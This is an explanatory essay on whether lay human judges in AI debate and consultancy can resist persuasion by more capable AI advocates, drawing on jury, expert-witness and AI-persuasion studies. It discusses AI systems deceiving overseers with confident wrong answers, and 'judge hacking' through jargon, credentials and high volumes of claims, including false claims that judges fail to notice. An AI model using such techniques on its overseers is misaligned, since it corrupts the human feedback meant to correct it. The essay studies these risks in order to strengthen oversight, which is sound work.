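# Can Lay Judges Resist Persuasion by Capable AI Advocates?

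## What it means for a judge to resist persuasion

In research on how to supervise AI systems, a judge is whoever hears the arguments about a question and gives the verdict. A lay judge is one without expertise in the subject. An advocate is a person or an AI system that argues for a particular answer, whether true or false. For example, two AI systems might disagree about whether a long mathematical proof contains an error. Each defends its answer in fluent prose, faster than anyone could check it, to a judge who has never studied the subject. The developer then uses the verdict to train the systems or to decide whether to trust one of them.

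Human judgments already shape how AI is trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. This depends on people recognizing good outputs, and often they can't. For example, judges may be unable to tell whether code will run by reading it, according to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn that where people can't distinguish true outputs from false ones, RLHF will train models merely to sound truthful. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe a worse case, in which an AI system gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though the system knows they are wrong. Researchers use the term "scalable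 oversight" for the general problem of supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisor.

### The debate proposal and its premise

One proposed solution is to set AI systems against each other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training reinforces whatever wins. After training, the developer can use a system's opening answer without running the debate, so the judge's verdicts matter mainly because they shape the systems during training.

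Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees the full list of considerations, but does not need to if both advocates are strong, because an advocate with a better line of attack would have used it. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can only check a proposed answer quickly can settle the problems in the class NP, while the same judge listening to two perfect advocates can settle those in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes perfect play in any board game of moderate length.

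All of this rests on Irving and colleagues' premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with a picture that only the advocates can see. The honest advocate says that the picture shows a cat and marks the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to defend a dog, answers that the green spot is a blade of grass. The honest advocate points out that if the spot were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the marked rectangle. Each lie has to fit the facts around it, so the liar has to keep adding lies until the dispute is about a single pixel, which the judge can look at.

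The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues did not establish whether the premise holds when the judge is a person with opinions, limited patience and no training in the subject. In its one measured experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest advocate chose them. This result is encouraging for the game but doesn't show how well people would judge. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, and that a judge might be unable to follow a long debate even if each step were checkable. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also questioned whether people can judge accurately when the advocates are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

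Theory does not settle the question either. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a formal model in which advocates reveal facts about the world one at a time. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, an honest advocate can reveal them all and the truth prevails. But the judge in this model draws exactly the right conclusion from every fact and is limited only in how many facts it can hear. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a human judge might draw the wrong conclusion from the facts presented.

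Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, concluded that only experiments on people could answer the question. In their view, debate would make a judge who corrects a bias once someone points it out better than any unaided person, but a judge who welcomes whatever confirms the bias would reward advocates for feeding it. There might be a threshold of ability between the two cases, and nobody knew which side of it people were on. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed starting with human advocates. In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert could not tell, so the misunderstanding was never corrected. In the next trial, judges could ask questions, and all of them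 picked the honest side. Two trials prove little, but they suggest that a verdict can depend on the procedure as much as on the judge's ability.

Language models have since removed the technical obstacle, and experiments with AI advocates are now common. Human judges have received less attention. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues still call the cognitive and social properties of their judgements "strikingly under-examined" in *AI alignment is a human problem*.

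Most of the experiments use debate, consultancy, or both. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers before a judge. In a consultancy, one advocate argues alone for an assigned answer, and the judge may question it. The assigned answer is usually correct in half of the consultancies, so that a judge who believes every advocate scores 50%. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, with a single unreliable expert and nobody to contradict it. It also resembles ordinary use, since the overseer of a deployed system is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

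These experiments differ from the 2018 proposal in how answers are chosen. In the proposal, the systems choose their own answers, may agree with each other, and never have to lie. In the experiments, researchers usually assign the answers so that one advocate in every debate defends a false one. Irving and colleagues favoured this for testing, because an honest advocate who beats every liar shows that honesty is the winning strategy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, see a drawback in that making an advocate defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look weaker than it is. Assigning answers may therefore explain part of any gap between debate and consultancy.

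### Measuring resistance

Resistance to persuasion needs more than one measure, because an advocate can change a judge's mind without making the judge's belief more accurate, or can make it more accurate but leave the judge far too confident.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. Persuasive shift is how far verdicts move toward the side that uses a given technique, whether or not that side is right. Calibration is how well a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence in each of 50 verdicts gets about 40 of them right.

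A judge might be right in 70 of 100 plain debates, and a rhetorical technique such as heavy jargon might move verdicts 9 points toward the side that uses it.

| Who uses the technique | Verdicts for the true answer | Verdicts for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 70 | 30 |
| Only the false side | 61 | 39 |
| Only the true side | 79 | 21 |
| Both sides | about 70 | about 30 |

The persuasive shift is half the difference between the two one-sided results, (79 − 61) / 2 = 9 points. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) used a similar formula to measure a shift of 8.6 points in debates about detective stories. If an experimenter gives the technique to the true side in half of the debates and to the false side in the other half, average accuracy is 70%, the same as without the technique. An experimenter who reports only that average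 might conclude that the judge ignores jargon.

Jargon helps whichever advocate uses it, though the average hides this advantage. An advocate with the false answer who uses jargon wins 39 debates in 100 instead of 30 if the opponent argues plainly, and about 30 instead of 21 if the opponent uses jargon too. The advocate with the true answer gains the same 9 points in either case. Because training rewards only wins, it would teach both advocates to use jargon. If they master it equally well, the effects roughly cancel, which is a real advantage of debate over consultancy, where there is no opponent. But they may not master it equally well, and training also searches through far more techniques than an experimenter thinks to test. If only the false side used three techniques of this size and their effects simply added up, the judge's accuracy would fall from 70% to 43%, worse than chance. That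 would be judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. Judge hacking is also a danger in recursive debates, which split a dispute into ever smaller questions.

For this reason, Kovařík and Carey propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. Irving and Askell similarly argue that experiments should test whether the winning strategy is honest. If an experimenter recruits advocates at random, honesty may win only because none of them has practised lying yet.

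Another defect of accuracy as a guide to training is that it counts all errors equally. A judge who approves a false answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, as Elasky and colleagues point out, whereas a judge who rejects a true answer only withholds a reward. A judge can also achieve high accuracy without evaluating any answers. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, approving all of them gives 70% accuracy.

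Calibration matters because confidence affects what people do with a verdict. To reward it, Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had placed on the true answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who puts 90% on the true answer scores −0.15, one who puts 50% on it scores −1, and one who puts 90% on the false answer scores −3.32. A judge who is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence averages −0.88, while an equally accurate judge who always reports 90% averages −1.10, which is worse than answering 50% every time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that consultancy raised confidence even among some judges who began wrong and stayed wrong.

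A judge's score also means little unless we know what the judge lacked. The judge may face an information gap, where the advocate has seen evidence that the judge has not, or a skill gap, where both see the same evidence but the judge cannot work through it as the advocate can. Early experimenters created information gaps, typically by hiding a text from the judge, because AI systems were not yet better than people at most tasks. In the words of Irving and colleagues, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". This substitution is imperfect because an honest advocate can close an information gap by quoting the decisive passage, but quoting does not help a judge who already has the whole text and cannot follow it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in reading experiments weakens once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding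 evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. Good results under an information gap are therefore weak evidence about advocates who reason better than their judges.

### Two routes to a verdict

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) gives the most influential psychological account of why people follow a technique instead of an argument. It describes two routes by which a message changes minds. On the central route, people think through the arguments and compare them with what else they know. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue that needs no such thought, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. The routes are the ends of a continuum, and cues matter more when people scrutinize the arguments less.

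People need both motivation and ability to stay near the central end. They are less motivated when the outcome does not affect them, and less able when they are distracted, know little about the topic, or find the message hard to understand. Petty and Cacioppo hold that even a highly motivated person who lacks the ability may have to fall back on cues. A lay judge with a skill gap is in much the same position. A developer can pay the judge to care about the verdict, but the judge will still lack the necessary knowledge.

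Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the part of the model that concerns motivation. They had 145 University of Missouri students listen to a recording arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Some students heard that the exam might begin the following year, others that it was ten years away. The recording gave either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones, and the experimenters attributed it to either a high-school class or a commission led by a Princeton professor. The commission won significantly more agreement than the high-school class only among students who heard that the exam was ten years away. Argument quality had a stronger effect on students who might have to take the exam. The interaction between involvement and credentials only just reached statistical significance,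 but Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements, where celebrity endorsers had more influence on readers with little interest in the product.

Length can act as a cue in the same way. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to be judging by rule of thumb agreed more with a message of nine arguments than with one of three. This rule makes some sense with human speakers, since someone who can give nine reasons has often studied the matter, but an AI advocate can produce nine reasons about as easily as three, for either answer. People can also sometimes gauge a human expert's trustworthiness from tone, confidence or crispness. UK AISI lists as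 an open question whether AI systems give any comparable signal.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue against dividing persuasion into two qualitatively distinct routes. The practical worry remains even if they are right, because it depends only on people with little time or knowledge relying on whatever is easiest to assess.

The central route does not reliably lead to the truth either. In the exam study, Petty and colleagues classed arguments as strong if people in a pretest had responded with mainly favourable thoughts, and as weak if they had responded with mainly objections. They did not check whether the strong arguments were true. A judge who weighs every argument carefully can still be persuaded by a false one if they cannot think of a convincing objection to it.

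## Jurors facing expert witnesses and unequal lawyers

Courts have long asked lay people to decide between skilled advocates, and researchers have measured the results since the 1950s. A juror is in much the same position as the lay judge of an AI debate. The lawyers know the case better than the juror does, choose what the juror hears, and want to win. In disputes about medicine or engineering, they also call expert witnesses, whose subject the juror may never have studied. Real trials are hard to study mainly because researchers have no independent record of the correct verdict to compare with the jury's.

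### Agreement with trial judges

With no known correct verdicts to compare juries against, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, in *The American Jury* (1966), asked trial judges how they would have decided the cases their juries heard. Their study covered 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated part of the study with 318 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. They used a questionnaire to ask the judges for their own verdicts before the jury gave its verdict.

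| | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the trial judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |
| Total agreement | 78% | 75% |

These figures split hung juries evenly between conviction and acquittal. If hung juries count as disagreements instead, agreement falls to about 75% in the older study and 70% in the newer one.

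Agreement between a trial judge and a jury doesn't prove that their verdict is correct. Both hear the same witnesses and lawyers, so a convincing liar may fool both. The jury researcher Shari Seidman Diamond wrote that "we cannot compare the jury's verdict with some gold standard of truth", because no dependable standard exists.

The agreement rate limits how accurate trial judges and juries can be. Whenever they disagree, one of them must be wrong, so with 25% disagreement their average accuracy cannot exceed 87.5%. The rate does not set a useful minimum, because nothing in the data rules out that both were wrong in cases where they agreed. If they made mistakes equally often and independently, 75% agreement would mean that each was right about 85% of the time. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since they sat through the same trial.

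The 75% agreement rate is also less impressive than it looks, because judges and juries both convict most defendants. In the newer study, trial judges would have convicted 81% and juries convicted 68%. A judge and jury who convicted at those rates without looking at the evidence would still agree in 61% of cases.

When a jury and the trial judge disagree, the jury has usually acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. Eisenberg and colleagues attribute this mainly to juries demanding stronger evidence. They asked trial judges to rate the case for conviction from 1 to 7. Where the rating was 4, juries convicted about half of the defendants and judges would have convicted 65%. Where it was 5, juries convicted nearly 80% and judges would have convicted over 90%. *Liberation Reconsidered* (Farrell and Givelber, 2010) summarizes a further explanation from Kalven and Zeisel, that juries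 feel free to act on values outside the law when the evidence is close. On either explanation, a jury and a trial judge can agree about what happened and still disagree about the verdict.

If jurors misunderstood difficult evidence, they should disagree with trial judges more often in complex cases. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign of this, and Kalven and Zeisel had also concluded that misunderstanding did not explain the disagreements. This is reassuring about ordinary criminal evidence but less so about scientific evidence, because trial judges are experts in law but usually laypeople in fields such as toxicology. Judges and jurors may agree because they rely on the same shortcuts. The overall figures also combine places with very different agreement rates, from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix, which may be due to differences in the cases that reach trial.

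### When credentials decide the verdict

An experimenter, unlike a court, can change one feature of a trial while holding the rest fixed. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 jury-eligible adults from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a fictitious trial adapted from real cases. A worker claimed that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. The defence admitted the exposure, so the only question was whether PCBs had caused the illness. All the evidence on that question came from two professors, one for each side.

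The experimenters varied the language and credentials of the plaintiff's expert. In one version of his testimony he used mostly everyday words and said, for example, that PCBs caused liver disease in rats, mice and monkeys. In the other he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged the two versions equivalent in content, and people in a pilot test found them about equally persuasive. The expert had either strong credentials, with degrees from prestigious universities and 45 articles on cancer, or modest ones, with degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer publications. The defence expert always had strong credentials and used technical language.

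| Plaintiff's expert | Jurors who sided with the plaintiff | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Credentials helped the expert when the testimony was hard to follow. When it was easy to follow, they gave him no advantage, and the expert with modest credentials did somewhat better, though the difference was not statistically significant. The two-route model predicts this reliance on cues. Petty and colleagues had varied how much their listeners cared, whereas Cooper and colleagues assumed that jurors care and varied how well they could follow the testimony.

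More surprisingly, technical language made the expert with strong credentials more persuasive. Jurors who heard him use jargon put the probability that PCBs had caused the illness at 96%, compared with 53% for those who heard him speak plainly. Cooper and colleagues had no ready explanation, but they suggest that impressive credentials and impressive-sounding language may work together as a cue. If so, an advocate with authority has a reason to be obscure, and a judge cannot count on competition to make advocates explain themselves clearly.

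The jurors had been listening. They correctly answered an average of 7.27 out of 10 true-or-false questions about the trial, and scores did not differ between the four versions. They could apparently remember what an expert had said without being able to judge whether it supported his conclusion. An experimenter who used such a quiz to check that lay judges had understood a debate could easily miss this problem.

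The study is small, with 12 to 16 jurors in each condition, and its statistics on verdicts are doubtful. Cooper and colleagues report p = .001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but groups of 12 and 16 cannot produce that value. The counts that best fit the published totals are 11 and 10 votes for the plaintiff, and the same test on those counts gives a p of about 0.18. The estimates of causation show a much larger contrast and are better evidence for the effect. But the experimenters assigned whole groups to a condition, so even these estimates come from only 19 viewing sessions. The experiment measured how much credentials persuaded jurors, and it could not measure accuracy because the trial was fictitious and had no correct verdict.

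### Does an opposing expert help?

The usual legal remedy for bad expert testimony is another expert. In *Daubert*, a 1993 case about scientific evidence, the US Supreme Court named opposing testimony as a safeguard against junk science. The proposal for AI debate rests on much the same assumption, that a judge who cannot find a flaw alone will recognize it once an opponent points it out.

Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* reports three studies run to find out why the safeguard was failing. The earlier evidence of failure came from an experiment in which mock jurors read a criminal trial transcript. The experimenters varied the quality of the research behind the defence expert's testimony and whether the prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave standard testimony, or one who addressed the defence expert's methods.

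Opposing testimony made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, whereas the Court had hoped it would hurt the defence expert mainly when the research was flawed. Jurors convicted more often whenever the prosecution called an expert, even when the defence expert's testimony was valid, and whether or not the prosecution's expert discussed methods. The experimenters also tried to vary the defence expert's credibility, which might have provided a check on Cooper and colleagues' result, but the manipulation failed with jurors from the community.

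This general scepticism is easy to confuse with better judgment. Suppose jurors believe sound and flawed testimony equally often, 60% of the time. An opposing expert who teaches them to see the flaw might cut belief in flawed testimony to 30% and leave belief in sound testimony at 60%. An opposing expert who only makes them distrust experts might cut both to 45%. An experimenter who tests only flawed testimony would see an improvement in both cases.

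A mock sexual assault trial with 155 participants had a more favourable result. When a defence expert explained the limits of invalid hair comparison testimony, jurors learned about those limits and more of them voted to acquit. But the hair testimony was invalid throughout, so we cannot tell from the acquittals alone whether jurors would still have trusted a sound analysis. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, the wider evidence shows that cross-examination and opposing experts help jurors see flaws only some of the time.

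In theory, cross-examination can also do harm. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi model two parties who gather evidence and choose what to disclose. Each may then question the other to persuade the court that its opponent is hiding something. They show that, without suitable safeguards, cross-examination makes the court's decisions worse.

Competing experts look better in a laboratory study where the right answers were known. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) gave participants maths problems from the SAT, a US college admission test, with two possible answers and 60 seconds for each problem. Participants won 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, two other participants saw the solution and each recommended an answer. One of the two benefited if the others answered correctly and the other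 had opposing interests, but nobody else knew which was which.

Standard theory predicts that participants would ignore these recommendations, because the experts faced no penalty for lying. But participants did better than a control group that worked alone. Much of the gain came from a simple rule of trusting the experts when both gave the same answer. Penalties for lying and the threat of verification often made the experts more honest and improved decisions further, and small penalties could work as well as large ones.

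The rule about agreement is useless in a debate where the experimenter has assigned opposite answers, because the advocates never agree. Boudreau and McCubbins also ran a version closer to debate, in which the experts always gave conflicting answers but could exchange reasons. Exchanging reasons didn't make the experts more honest, but participants still improved, and by more than when the experts gave conflicting answers without reasons. So lay judges can learn from an argument between an honest expert and a liar. However, the participants were judging school mathematics, where a good reason may be enough to let someone check the answer themselves, which jurors can rarely do when weighing toxicology.

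### Unequal lawyers

To measure how much a lawyer affects the outcome of a case, a researcher has to separate the lawyer's skill from the strength of the case. This is difficult because good lawyers tend to get promising cases. A rule in Philadelphia made it possible. From April 1993, a clerk assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender's office, which employs salaried lawyers. Trial judges appointed private lawyers for the other four, at the county's expense.

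*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) analysed 3,157 of these defendants from 1994 to 2005. The rotation left little room for choice, although it was not random, and the two groups looked similar in age, race and criminal record. But many defendants later changed lawyers because of conflicts of interest or because their families raised money for a private one. By the formal arraignment, the public defender represented 59.2% of the defendants first assigned to it and 15.5% of the rest.

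Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would bring back the selection problem, so Anderson and Heaton compared them by first assignment, then scaled up the difference to account for switching. Of the defendants first assigned to appointed lawyers, 26.2% received life sentences, 6.7 percentage points more than the 19.5% of those first assigned to the public defender. The share represented by the public defender was 43.7 points higher among those first assigned to it, so having a public defender reduced the life-sentence rate by 6.7 / 0.437, or about 15 points.

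After adjustment for the defendants' histories and charges, the rate of life sentences was 16 percentage points lower, a 62% reduction. Expected time in prison fell by 24%. Murder convictions fell by 19%, but this result is weaker because it depends on the adjustments and is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. About 80% of defendants in both groups were convicted of at least one charge, with no detectable difference between the groups.

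Other researchers have found effects in the same direction. Anderson and Heaton cite a study of federal courts by Radha Iyengar, who also used random assignment and found that public defenders reduced expected sentences by 16%. David Abrams and Albert Yoon found that within the public defender's office of Clark County, Nevada, each extra year of a lawyer's experience was associated with a 1.7% shorter sentence.

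These results show that outcomes depend on the lawyer even in murder cases, but not that better lawyers are better at persuading juries. Having a public defender raised the chance of a guilty plea by 21 percentage points, and Anderson and Heaton suggest that many of these clients avoided a murder conviction by pleading guilty to a lesser charge. In such cases the lawyer's skill lay in advising the client and bargaining with the prosecutor, and no jury heard an argument. About a quarter of defendants in each group also gave up their right to a jury.

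A more direct comparison of verdicts covers 89 cases with two defendants, one represented by a public defender and the other by an appointed lawyer. Courts acquitted 25 of the public defenders' clients of all charges and 16 of the others. The comparison groups defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, so selection may explain part of the gap.

The study also doesn't show which lawyers brought verdicts closer to the truth, because nobody knows how many of the 3,157 defendants were guilty of murder. The public defender probably improved accuracy by protecting some innocent clients whom appointed lawyers would have failed, and reduced it by winning lighter outcomes for some murderers, but we don't know how often each happened.

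The source of the difference is clearer. Anderson and Heaton interviewed 20 lawyers and trial judges, who described appointed lawyers as poorly paid and isolated. Appointed lawyers had little financial incentive to prepare a case thoroughly, while the public defender put two lawyers on each case, with investigators when needed. Much of an advocate's advantage may therefore come from work done before anyone speaks in court. Two copies of the same AI model would have equal resources, but one answer may still be easier to argue for persuasively than the other.

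### Two advocates or one investigator

In the adversarial system of English-speaking countries, the parties find and present the evidence while the trial judge mostly listens, whereas in the inquisitorial system of continental Europe, the trial judge actively helps gather it. AI oversight involves a similar choice between having two advocates argue against each other and giving the judge more power to investigate.

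In a 1972 experiment by Thibaut and colleagues, either two people presented the facts of a case, one for each side, or one person presented them all. The bias that decision makers brought to the case influenced their verdicts less when there were two presenters. Opposing advocates may therefore help when a judge starts out with a mistaken belief.

Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) tested how well adversarial and inquisitorial procedures revealed hidden facts. Two parties disputed a sum of money before a referee. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the evidence and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses. When only the party in the wrong knew the damaging fact, the inquisitorial referee uncovered more and decided more accurately. When the deserving party had a clue about what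 the opponent was hiding, the adversarial procedure did better.

The same condition applies to debate between AI systems, where an honest advocate can press the liar on a point only if it suspects something is wrong there. In their argument for debate, Irving and colleagues assume it will suspect this, because in their game the honest advocate can see the whole picture and the judge cannot.

In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) looked separately at disputes in which the decisive fact never came out, and found that adversarial referees were more likely than inquisitorial ones to divide the money equally. In a 2004 analysis of the same data, they also found that the inquisitorial decisions were more accurate in these disputes. Splitting the difference is a natural response to two confident stories that one cannot check. A debate judge has to choose one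 answer, but might express the same uncertainty by reporting confidence close to 50%.

### From mock juries to AI advocates

Mock trials leave out much of what a jury does. Cooper and colleagues' jurors watched one hour of video with no cross-examination, then gave their verdicts alone. In *Juries Judging Science*, Hans treats group deliberation as a distinct part of a jury's competence, and Cooper and colleagues thought it could help or hurt. Jurors might notice in discussion that they were relying on an expert's titles, or those who had followed the science might give way to those who had not. Mock jurors also know that nobody will go to prison or lose compensation because of them. The trial judges' verdicts in the agreement studies had no consequences either, since they were hypothetical.

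The jury results are even less certain when applied to AI advocates. A criminal jury should acquit when in doubt, but a debate judge usually has no default answer, so jury leniency is weak evidence about which AI advocate would win. An AI system has no degrees or job title, although it can cite authorities and write like an expert. Witnesses risk prosecution for perjury, and trial judges can exclude testimony before a jury hears it, but AI advocates face comparable restraints only if a developer builds them in.

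How much practice an advocate gets may matter more than any of this. A trial lawyer learns from a limited number of verdicts over a career, while an AI advocate can train on many thousands, perhaps enough to discover the mix of jargon and authority that worked in the PCB trial. Experimenters who study AI advocates can choose questions whose answers they already know, which gives them a great advantage over jury researchers.

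## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The lawyers in the jury research differed in pay and preparation, but none could write a page of argument in under a second, as an AI can. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI advocates with the most persuasive people they could recruit. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and preregistered their main analyses. They published the results in June and later added a follow-up survey to the paper.

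### The contest

The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy and whether to raise the state pension age. Each participant rated a stance on three items, each scored from 0 to 100, and then discussed it by text with an advocate who argued for it. The advocate was either a person or an AI system, and participants did not know which. They could leave after two turns, but the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards they rated the stance again.

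A control group chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o about a topic unrelated to politics. An advocate's effect is how much higher its participants rated the stance at the end than the control group did, adjusted for their initial ratings. This comparison removes any change caused merely by chatting or by answering the same questions twice.

The human advocates came from four groups:

- The 132 random laypeople were ordinary workers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. They earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth.
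- The 87 tournament winners came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 Prolific workers who had competed over four elimination rounds.
- The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies that everyone would argue about and received pay for about eight hours of research.
- The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and typically had about 10,000 conversations behind them. They earned £140 an hour.

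The four best advocates in each group except the random laypeople won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which increased with their persuasive effect relative to AI's.

| Advocate | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
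| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved attitudes by 12.9 points, more than 1.5 times as far as the debaters did. Talent and preparation clearly helped the debaters, since they moved attitudes nearly twice as far as the random laypeople did.

Even the best individuals behind these averages do not seem to match AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each advocate in the first two experiments, and the highest estimate was 9.9 points. Their method pulls extreme estimates toward the group average, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. But without that adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, and chance alone would produce about 16.

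AI's lead over people was larger among participants who knew less about the issue. It was 7.0 points for those at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 for those at the 75th. By definition, lay judges are at the low end of this range of knowledge.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. In the June version of the paper, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence over the control group and the AI raised it by 17.2 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that people may treat fractions of a pound differently from real donations.

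An advocate may change what people think without changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that these did not correspond to the effects on attitudes, and that conversations full of information did less to produce action. This gap matters less for a judge, because giving a verdict is closer to stating a belief than to signing a petition.

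### Speed and the number of claims

To find out why AI won, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides, starting by coaching 43 of the debaters. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the participant, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance.

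The other method was to make the AI's replies slower and shorter. In the first experiment, debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. In the second, some participants talked to an AI whose replies were about 51 words long and took about 92 seconds. The unconstrained AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, while the constrained AI tied with them, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

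The constraint also reduced claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims an advocate makes in a conversation, from about 37 to 12. Participants rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower both on the strength of its arguments and on how much they learned from it. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by roughly half as much. Across all the human and AI conditions, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). Counting only accurate claims lowered R² to 0.75.

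This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't establish that the number of claims is the cause. The constraint changed length, speed and claim density together, and a high R² is easier to get from a handful of averages than from thousands of conversations. The experimenters also prevented people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply, which may have slowed the human advocates more than an ordinary chat would.

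The debaters' results do not quite fit the explanation either. After coaching, they made 54% more claims, but this was an increase of only about 1.6, to about 4.6 claims per conversation. The constrained AI made 12 and only tied with them. Skilled people may therefore be more persuasive per claim than AI, which makes up the difference by making more claims.

An earlier study with the same lead author had already pointed to volume. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological persuasion techniques, such as appealing to the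 listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, making 25 fewer claims in the later experiment should have reduced the constrained AI's gain by 7.5 points. The actual reduction was 4.2 points, so each additional claim probably adds less as claims accumulate.

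Neither study shows why a high volume of claims persuades people. Participants may have changed their minds after considering each fact, which would be the central route to persuasion. Or they may have taken the number of facts as a sign that the advocate knew the subject, as people seem to do when they agree more with nine arguments than with three. David Rand, a co-author of the 2025 study, favours the first explanation and told Temple Law that facts work best on people who are paying attention. But a participant who gets 37 claims in 14 minutes sees a new one about every 23 seconds while also writing replies, so even an attentive participant could check very few of them.

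### False claims that participants did not notice

The most important result for judging is that participants who encountered many false claims felt hardly more deceived than those who encountered few. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only r = 0.05 between participants' sense of being lied to and the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation. That share therefore explained about a quarter of 1% of the variation in how deceived people felt.

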